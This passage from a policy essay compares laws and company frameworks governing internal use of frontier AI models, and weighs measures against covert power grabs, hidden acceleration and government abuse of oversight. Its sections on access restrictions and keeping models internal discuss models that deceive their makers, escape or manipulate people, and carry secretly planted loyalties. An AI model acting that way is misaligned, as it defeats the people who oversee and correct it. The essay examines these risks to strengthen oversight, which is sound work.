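- review its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company;
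- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The summaries are confidential. Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries don't have to include the underlying test data, that nobody independent verifies them, and that the statute doesn't define "extensively". A company can therefore decide for itself whether daily use by 50 engineers, or a weekend trial by the whole staff, is extensive.

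The definition of catastrophic risk matters even more. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chief executive who closely directs a hacking campaign provides human oversight, so the campaign wouldn't fit the cyberattack category. A propaganda campaign would usually fall outside the definition too. Faster research counts only if it makes such an incident more likely. A company could therefore send California complete and accurate summaries that mention neither a covert power grab nor a doubling of its research pace.

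The compute threshold may also leave out some important models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below it. The statute counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, towards the total. If McCandlish's figures include that training, most of those models are not frontier models under California law, and neither are internal models trained with similar compute.

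SB 53 is more useful for exposing lies. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company puts it in that document. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects that how strictly California interprets the law's vague terms will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

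### New York, Illinois and the gaps that remain

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Kwon and Casper examined the act soon after it was signed and found that its provisions on internal use closely match California's, including the quarterly summaries and the lack of a definition for "extensively".

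New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also requires developers to register, so the state knows which companies to ask, but not which models they have. However, Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the act, so officials lose one of the few ways they might hear of a hidden project.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which may be late. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

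Apart from unclear scope, Kwon and Casper find two gaps common to the laws they studied. One is that the laws check compliance at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously. Customers want stable versions of released models, but a company can retrain an internal model every night and connect it to new tools the next morning, so a quarterly summary may describe a model that no longer exists.

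The other gap is that regulators know only what the company tells them. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine public models and may notice problems, but they don't examine internal ones. Officials can demand records, but they need some information before they know what to demand. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug trials, where companies submit their plans before testing begins. The nuclear comparison is a good argument for resident inspectors, but at an AI company they would need usage logs in place of a plant's monitoring data, and none of these laws clearly requires a company to keep such logs.

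Concern about internal use has spread beyond AI safety researchers. In October 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that works on democracy and civil liberties, published a brief titled *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*. In it, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

### Proposals in Washington

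The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would direct evaluators to look for scheming and loss of human control. Officials could demand a model's code, training data and weights. But Kwon and Casper found that enforcement would apply only to systems released outside the company, so a developer would face no penalty under the bill for keeping a dangerous model to itself. Loss of control is especially likely in internal use, where models have fewer safeguards and more permissions. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

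Newer proposals address internal use directly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a policy framework, not yet a bill, that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Anthropic's chief executive outlines broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start developing a model or try to deploy one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed auditor would provide oversight. Covering internal deployment explicitly would settle whether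 internal use counts as deployment, but the law would still have to define when a test becomes a deployment.

Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also advocated embedded evaluators across the industry. For now, companies' own policies contain the most specific rules on automated research.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can cross in two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

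1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant AI help. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained without such help, over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

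The policy measures progress in ratios. In its example, compute and algorithms each used to multiply capability by 3 a year, so capability grew ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of that growth into one, for an 81-fold increase. If compute still contributed a factor of 3, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three years of their old progress in one year. This matches Cotra's calculation.

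The July revision also narrowed the threshold. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The company reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is sensible for predicting a runaway loop, but it means a company could hand over most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold.

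*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's securities filings, which show how quickly the company's view changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Four days later, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's estimates of the pace and of AI's part in it appeared to satisfy both conditions. There was more doubt about the July models. METR had said it was plausible that the threshold had been crossed, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking this had not happened by then.

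On 10 November, Anthropic filed a further amendment stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. These statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations.

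Acting on expectations allows an earlier response than waiting for benchmark scores, which arrive after the research that produced them, but outsiders can't check forecasts that Anthropic keeps redacted. Zinner notes that the filing omits which models the company expects to accelerate research, by how much and when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, so someone who didn't read securities filings could easily have missed the disclosure.

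### What Anthropic has to do next

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its plan as a company is to:

- carry out ambitious security research projects;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems;
- test Claude's alignment systematically, and test its safeguards against misuse more thoroughly than outside bug hunters do;
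- publish progress and notable findings, subject to review by at least one independent expert party.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company is committed to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals once it reaches this threshold, but Anthropic calls the goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic's target date for comprehensive central records, which it calls "eyes on everything", is 1 January 2027, seven weeks after it told investors it had crossed the threshold. Its target for a long list of security improvements is July 2027. In its roadmap, Anthropic had said it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research.

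Anthropic has finished some of the work. It now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic and has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This could make it harder for an insider to swap in a secretly altered model. But it has stopped routinely checking samples of its later-stage training data against Claude's published constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Few other checks might catch someone planting a secret loyalty, though a small sample could easily miss a handful of harmful examples.

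Anthropic's policy already requires some disclosure of internal models. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The 30 days run from that determination, even if staff started using the model earlier.

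Anthropic promises to delay development only under conditions that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparably capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If such rivals exist but all have strong safeguards, it must delay until its own safeguards match theirs. The first condition is hard to meet while other companies are close behind, and the second fails if even one such rival lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic argues that without these conditions, careful companies could fall behind and leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

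The policy addresses misuse by the company's leaders only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

The policy's binding procedures leave much of the power with the chief executive, who approves each risk report together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Staff can report violations anonymously, and if a complaint is about the officer, they must also have the option of sending it to a board member. The policy doesn't guarantee that option for complaints about the chief executive.

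California may not be able to enforce these promises, even though SB 53 penalises companies that break their published frameworks. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it meets such legal requirements through separate documents, so breaking the policy would not automatically break the law.

At the end of November, Anthropic went further than its policy clearly required. Deutscher reports that it delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to develop better safeguards, and that OpenAI took a similar step. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes Anthropic's measure as a pause in general releases. Pausing pretraining delays a stronger model, but pausing only releases widens the capability gap if staff keep using the models. Neither measure stops staff from using existing internal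 models to plan the next training run.

### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. One sign of it is that, for several months, OpenAI develops new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

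The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets two thresholds. The first is reached when AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and the second when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Google reviews the safety case before large-scale internal deployment of models that reach these thresholds, and also recommends tighter security.

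If the paces the two companies refer to are comparable, Anthropic's threshold is twice the old speed of progress, while OpenAI's threshold for stopping is five times. In Cotra's simple model, if half of past progress came from better methods, doubling the speed requires a ninefold labour uplift, and a fivefold speed requires an 81-fold uplift. OpenAI's rule is stricter once it applies, but its researchers could become several times faster than Anthropic's before reaching this threshold. Google gives no number for acceleration, so it has more room to decide whether its models have crossed the threshold.

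None of the three companies' thresholds for automated research depends on who controls the model. Giving a chief executive sole access to a strong model wouldn't cross any of them unless the model also made research much faster or could automate it.

The table compares what each set of rules requires for internal use.

| Rules | Logging | Disclosure | Cap | Misuse by the company's own leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
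| EU AI Act and code | No general usage log | Model Report, due when the model reaches the market; serious incidents at any stage | Code signatories stop if they judge the risk unacceptable | Not named; the code treats insiders as a security threat |
| California's SB 53 | No | Public framework; confidential risk summaries, normally quarterly; incidents | No | Not named |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Much like California's, with registration and faster incident reports | No | Not named |
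| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | No general usage log | Framework and incidents; independent audits from 2028 | No | Not named |
| Anthropic's policy | Central logs, due in January 2027 | Risk reports every three to six months; 30 days for much riskier internal models | Delay only in situations that depend on rivals | Chief executive named, but only in recommendations for the industry |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | No general usage log | Mainly test results at release | Halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Not named |
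| Google's framework, September 2025 | No general usage log | May alert governments to serious unmitigated risks | Safety review before large internal deployments past a threshold | Not named |

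## Where preventing power grabs and slowing development agree and conflict

There is a serious argument for using the same limits against both covert power grabs and hidden acceleration, even though a rule that slows AI research may do nothing to stop someone plotting to seize power. Stix and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion inside one company could let it accumulate power without anyone outside detecting it, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

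### The argument that one set of limits serves both ends

The argument has four premises:

1. A secret lead in AI makes a power grab feasible.
2. Automated AI research widens the lead.
3. Limits on internal use shrink the lead or expose it.
4. The limits help whether aligning AI proves easy or hard.

If all four are true, people who fear a coup and people who fear runaway research should want the same rules. That could matter politically, because an official who doubts that an AI would turn on its makers may readily believe that a person would seize power.

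However, a lead can be dangerous even when it is public, because exposing it helps only if other people have the tools and authority to respond. If a company announces that its models are a year ahead of everyone else's, the government can demand audits and look for other suppliers. But Forethought expects that a company so far ahead could become the main provider of AI for designing military systems, and the only one with enough expertise to vet them. Nobody else could then check the designs for a hidden loyalty.

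Some power grabs don't require a lead in AI. Governments often have legal powers that they barely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour that anyone can buy, a head of state could investigate every opponent for minor offences and leave supporters alone. Obedient AI could also replace the officials who run elections. Forethought compares this danger to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers. Revenue from taxing AI companies could have the same effect. Limits on unreleased models would not prevent any of this, but slower development would give legislatures more time to decide questions such as whose orders a military robot must obey.

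How much automation widens a lead depends on how much it speeds up research and how soon rivals automate too. If one of two evenly matched companies doubles its pace of progress and the other does the same six months later, the leader gains six months of progress at the old pace, and the gap then stops growing. If automation makes research ten times faster, the same head start puts the leader four and a half years ahead at the old pace. The premise that automation widens a lead is therefore much stronger for a runaway loop than for the doubling METR measured at Anthropic.

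Forethought warns that a company with a large lead could also defend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects. Supporters of caps have reason to take the lobbying seriously, because a rule that halved every company's pace would also halve the rate at which a faster rival closed the gap. A rival that needed two years to catch up would now need four.

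The government's choice of limit also matters. At Anthropic's recent pace, a nine-week delay in disclosure hides about 5 points of progress on its benchmark index. Halving the pace would cut that to 2.5 points, while requiring disclosure within two weeks would cut it to 1.1 without slowing development. Fast disclosure is therefore the better way to reduce secrecy, but slowing development requires a cap. Restricting how many employees can use a model does little for either goal.

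The argument is weakest in assuming that the same limits are suitable whether or not alignment works. Forethought does argue that coups are a danger either way. A leader can align a model to themselves if alignment works, and a plotter may rely on a deceptive model if it fails without anyone noticing. Logs, audits for hidden goals and slower research are useful in both cases.

The case for restricting access depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is hard, keeping most people away from a dangerous model is sensible, because every extra user and connection gives it another chance to escape or manipulate someone. If alignment is easy, the model follows instructions, so the danger comes from whoever gives them, and restricting access gives a few people a monopoly on the model.

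### Access for one, several, many or none

Forethought compares four arrangements for a dangerous capability. It weighs the danger of a coup against the danger of proliferation, the spread of the capability to terrorists or foreign adversaries. The table follows Forethought's advice and adds reasons where Forethought gives none.

| Who has access | Danger of a coup | Danger of proliferation | Advice |
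|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | Very high, since nobody else can match or check them | Low if security is good | Strongly against |
| Several trusted actors | Lower, if they are independent and watch each other | Some, since each may leak | The best choice for most dangerous capabilities |
| Many people, or the public | Lowest, since no group has an advantage | High for weapons, negligible for most other abilities | Release whatever is safe to release |
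| Nobody | Low, until somebody gets around the guardrails | Low | Acceptable only if nobody can get around them |

The approach in the last row has a risk that is easy to miss. If a company bans everyone from using a capability but its chief executive can lift the ban privately, the rule gives the chief executive the exclusive access it was meant to prevent.

Giving several people access to the model may be better than giving it to one person or to many. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person with access independently has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a plot, and a 0.1% chance each year of stealing or leaking the model.

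| People with access | Chance that nobody reports the plot | Chance of a theft or leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 5% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 18% |
| 3,000 | Practically zero | 95% |

On these numbers, going from 5 people to 50 removes most of the plotters' chance of staying hidden and adds a fairly small risk of theft. Beyond 200 people, the extra protection is tiny and theft becomes likely. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence, though. Fifty people who owe their jobs to the same executive may all keep quiet, so the trusted users should come from different institutions. A company can also reduce the risk of theft by giving people access through an interface instead of sharing the weights.

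The right arrangement differs between capabilities, and Forethought gives separate advice for four of them:

- **Military research** should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it. Private companies should not develop weapons that could enable a coup without government supervision.
- **Hacking ability** should go first to people who secure critical systems, especially at AI companies and in the military, and to others later. Several parties should monitor the defenders, because someone asked to find and fix flaws could quietly exploit them.
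- **AI R&D ability** should be open to employees from several teams and to auditors, so that nobody can plant a loyalty too sophisticated for the others to find.
- **Strategy and persuasion** should be public where possible. Otherwise, the company's board and staff, auditors, politicians from every party and foreign governments should have access.

The advice on AI R&D conflicts most directly with slowing development. Auditors need a strong research model to find hidden loyalties in another strong model, but every additional researcher with access to the research model can also use it to build the next model.

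A company can avoid much of this conflict by limiting the amount of use instead of the number of users. For example, 500 people from different teams and outside bodies could have access, while a cap limits the chip-hours that anyone may spend on improving models. Auditors would need their own guaranteed share of the chips, because they can't use a model well without enough computing power.

Brinton's rule would force companies to release their models by allowing research only with publicly released ones. Executives would lose their private lead in research, but each release would also give hackers a stronger tool and every competitor a better research assistant. The leading company might slow down slightly while the rest of the industry speeds up. That would suit someone who mainly fears one company getting far ahead, but not someone who thinks the whole field is moving too fast.

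### Keeping future models internal for good

OpenAI and Anthropic may be heading towards the arrangement the coups report warns against most strongly. Mills reports that both already have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have sold. In the debate over whether to keep future models internal, some insiders think the safety problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

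Stopping training would slow development, but stopping releases might not, because staff could keep using each new model to build its successor. Chips that would have served customers could go to research instead. The company would lose revenue, which might limit how many chips it could buy later, but it could keep selling its older models. The public might see the AI boom slow down while research inside the companies continued at full speed.

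Employees who favour keeping models internal reasonably worry that a model the company can't reliably control would have far more opportunities to do harm if it were sold to millions of people. But the model they describe can deceive its own makers, and one researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Such a model would be dangerous inside the company too, especially if it was writing the code for the next one.

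Anthropic's remark that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" is correct about both covert power grabs and hidden acceleration. The company also stated the principle that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, but it named no outside body that would get access to a model it decided never to sell.

Forethought recommends giving trusted outsiders the same access to powerful strategic capabilities that the company's executives and the head of state have. If that is too dangerous, it recommends at least letting them monitor how others use those capabilities, with transcripts going to several independent parties. A company could meet these conditions without releasing the model publicly. A small group of outside experts with full access would be much better placed to notice a power grab than a large number of customers using an older model.

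Companies could also release products made with their models instead of the models themselves, as some insiders favour. Mills cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that someone at Anthropic proved with a version of Claude the public can't use. The published proof showed outsiders roughly how good the model was at mathematics. They would get no such evidence of a model's skill at political strategy, because nobody has to publish a campaign plan. Product releases would therefore reveal the least about some of the abilities most useful to someone plotting a power grab.

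### The cryptography request

The dispute over AI and cryptography in late 2026 shows what restricting one dangerous capability can involve. Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. A faction that could secretly break it might read its opponents' messages or forge official ones.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the issue had been developing since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

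The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The request combined a cap on the task with a cap on the number of people.

The NSA may go further by requiring government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, according to draft rules described in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. The agency is also considering a right to see any significant code-breaking findings first, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Its sources said Anthropic's work had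 been on hold since October and Google's had practically stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. But they did not announce a pause, and they defended testing, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

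The companies cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports this objection. A third laboratory, perhaps abroad, could probably find them too.

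There is a strong case for keeping the attack methods secret for a while, because organisations can protect themselves without learning how the attack works. They can switch to post-quantum cryptography, replacement standards that rely on different mathematics. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades on 2 December, with the backing of eight technology companies. Upgrading before the methods are published resembles Forethought's advice to put defenders first, but it was possible only because replacement standards already existed, and few other dangerous capabilities have a comparable defence ready.

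Confining cryptography research to a small team is harder to justify than pausing it. A pause leaves nobody with access, whereas a small team under one agency comes close to giving access to a single actor. If every company also had to show the NSA its findings first, only the NSA would know what all of them had discovered. Because its job includes breaking codes, it might want to use a weakness before anyone repaired it.

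The pause also set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories continued working on code-breaking during that time, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the American lead in this field. Some non-American cryptographers could also lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

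The restriction does almost nothing to slow AI development, because a model barred from working on cryptography can still design experiments and write training code. The NSA was worried about encryption, not the pace of AI research, so the restriction is best judged by whether it makes misuse less likely. That depends heavily on who supervises the small team and who can switch off the new safeguards.

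### When the overseer is the threat

Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when", Geo News reports. Code-breaking is a matter of national security, and a private company has no more right to decide than the government does. But whoever makes that decision can also give the capability to allies and withhold it from opponents.

The NSA already has more influence over unreleased models than the public knew. VandeHei reports that it scrutinises them and occasionally slows them down, in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He regards the government's handling of the encryption problem as smart and proactive, and it is hard to fault officials for reacting quickly to such a danger. But if officials block a release in secret, legislators can't ask whether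 they had a good reason, and the company's staff may still be able to use the model.

One official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, also both oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and chairs the president's task force on advanced AI. The reporting contains no allegation that Clayton or the NSA has used a model for partisan purposes. The worry is that the same arrangement would let a future official do so.

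A government could abuse its oversight of internal use in at least four ways:

1. It learns from a confidential report that a company has a powerful new capability and demands sole access to it.
2. It enforces a cap against a company that resists its demands, and grants a friendly company an exemption.
3. It fills supervisory posts with loyal people, who then see every log and approve the projects they like.
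4. It merges the leading companies into one national project and puts an ally in charge.

The first three require only a change in who applies the rules. For example, Stix and colleagues suggest that access to internal models could depend partly on security clearance, which would keep out some spies and thieves. But the government decides who gets a clearance, so it could also keep out anyone likely to object. Stix and colleagues also suggest that companies could offer the government transparency in exchange for energy and better security. A company that depends on the government for electricity would find it harder to refuse an improper request.

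Merging the companies would create the sharpest conflict between the two goals. Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its models better. It would probably also be the easiest arrangement to slow down. But no rival would be capable enough to audit the project for secret loyalties, it would have no commercial reason to share its best models, and the military would rely on one supplier. Forethought advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government centralises anyway, several organisations should be able to sell access to the resulting models.

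The remedy for government abuse is to divide oversight so that no faction controls all of it. Forethought wants information about frontier models to reach the executive, several legislators from each major party, and expert bodies outside the company. For a national project, it adds the courts and ideally allied countries. Including each major party matters because one party may control the presidency and both houses of the legislature, and dividing power among the branches would then achieve little.

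Contracts can also divide power. If a company's terms of service forbid partisan use of its models, the government can't change those terms by itself. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert several independent people whenever someone asks for help with a coup. If the alerts went only to the White House, a president planning a coup would learn that it had been detected before anyone outside the White House did.

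Pausing a project should be easier than gaining access to a model without guardrails. Any one of several bodies might be able to stop a dangerous project for two weeks, but extending the stop could require a court's approval. Giving anyone a model without guardrails could require agreement from the company, the executive branch and legislators of both main parties. A malicious official could then delay a company's work, but couldn't easily take it over. Without the short time limit, officials could use repeated pauses to punish a company.

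Dividing oversight takes time and increases the risk of leaks. For the cryptographic weaknesses, legislators would have needed to know that the danger existed, which companies had stopped work and who still had access, but not the method of attack. That information would have let them question the NSA's decision without giving foreign spies much they could use.

The most visible federal arrangement so far relies on voluntary promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the safety commitments that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 29 September. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the signatories are due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors hired by the companies are less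 exposed to political pressure than government inspectors, but more exposed to pressure from the executives who pay them. Reporting to both the board and a group of legislators from different parties would make the auditors harder for executives or government officials to silence.

### How the measures compare

The ratings below assume that the company or government carries out each measure honestly. "Insider misuse" includes misuse by officials with access, and "speed" means the overall pace of AI development.

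| Measure | Insider misuse | Hidden leads | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs with independent reviewers | Helps: reviewers can connect suspicious requests from different sessions | Helps a little: logs show how much research AI does, but outsiders see them only if someone shares them | No effect: recording research does not limit it |
| Approval by several people | Helps: a plotter has to persuade or replace more colleagues | No effect: the approvers may all work inside the company | Helps a little: some experiments have to wait |
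| Fast disclosure to several branches and parties | Helps a little: staff can expose false statements about access, but a small project may not show up in the figures | Helps a lot: less progress happens before outsiders hear of it | Little effect: a warning may lead to a pause or encourage rivals to race |
| Resident evaluators | Helps a little: they may hear about unusual projects, but a few people can't watch everyone | Helps: they can learn about models the company never plans to sell | No effect: they can raise the alarm but not stop the work |
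| AI research with released models only | Little effect: insiders can still use unreleased models for hacking or political planning | Helps: a company must release a model before building on it | Little effect: the leader loses a few weeks, but rivals get a better research tool |
| Cap on chip-hours for AI research | Helps a little: a large private training run would use chips that someone counts | Helps a little: slower progress leaves less to hide | Helps only if the cap is deep: halving the labour uplift slows progress by less than a quarter |
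| Limit on model capability | Helps a little: plotters have a weaker model but can run many copies | Helps: no company may go far beyond a limit that outsiders can check | Helps: it blocks some progress, though companies may improve in ways the measure misses |
| Access for fewer employees | Makes it worse: the remaining users have fewer witnesses, although thieves have fewer targets | Makes it worse: fewer people know what the model can do | Little effect: a few accounts can run thousands of agents |
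| Access for independent auditors and agencies | Helps a lot: they can search for hidden loyalties with equally strong tools | Helps a lot: they can test the model themselves | Little effect: auditing does not speed up research unless the auditors also build models |
| Frontier models kept internal for good | Makes it worse: insiders alone control the strongest systems | Makes it worse: the gap can grow without a release to reveal it | Little effect: staff can still use each model to build the next |
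| Research on one capability confined to a small team under one agency | Makes it worse: few people could expose misuse by the team or the agency | Makes it worse: other experts can't judge how far the work has gone | Little effect: it slows one field while general AI research continues |
| One national AI project | Makes it worse: one faction could control the only strong supplier | Makes it worse: no domestic rival is capable enough to check its claims | Could help: it ends domestic racing, but competition with other countries may continue |
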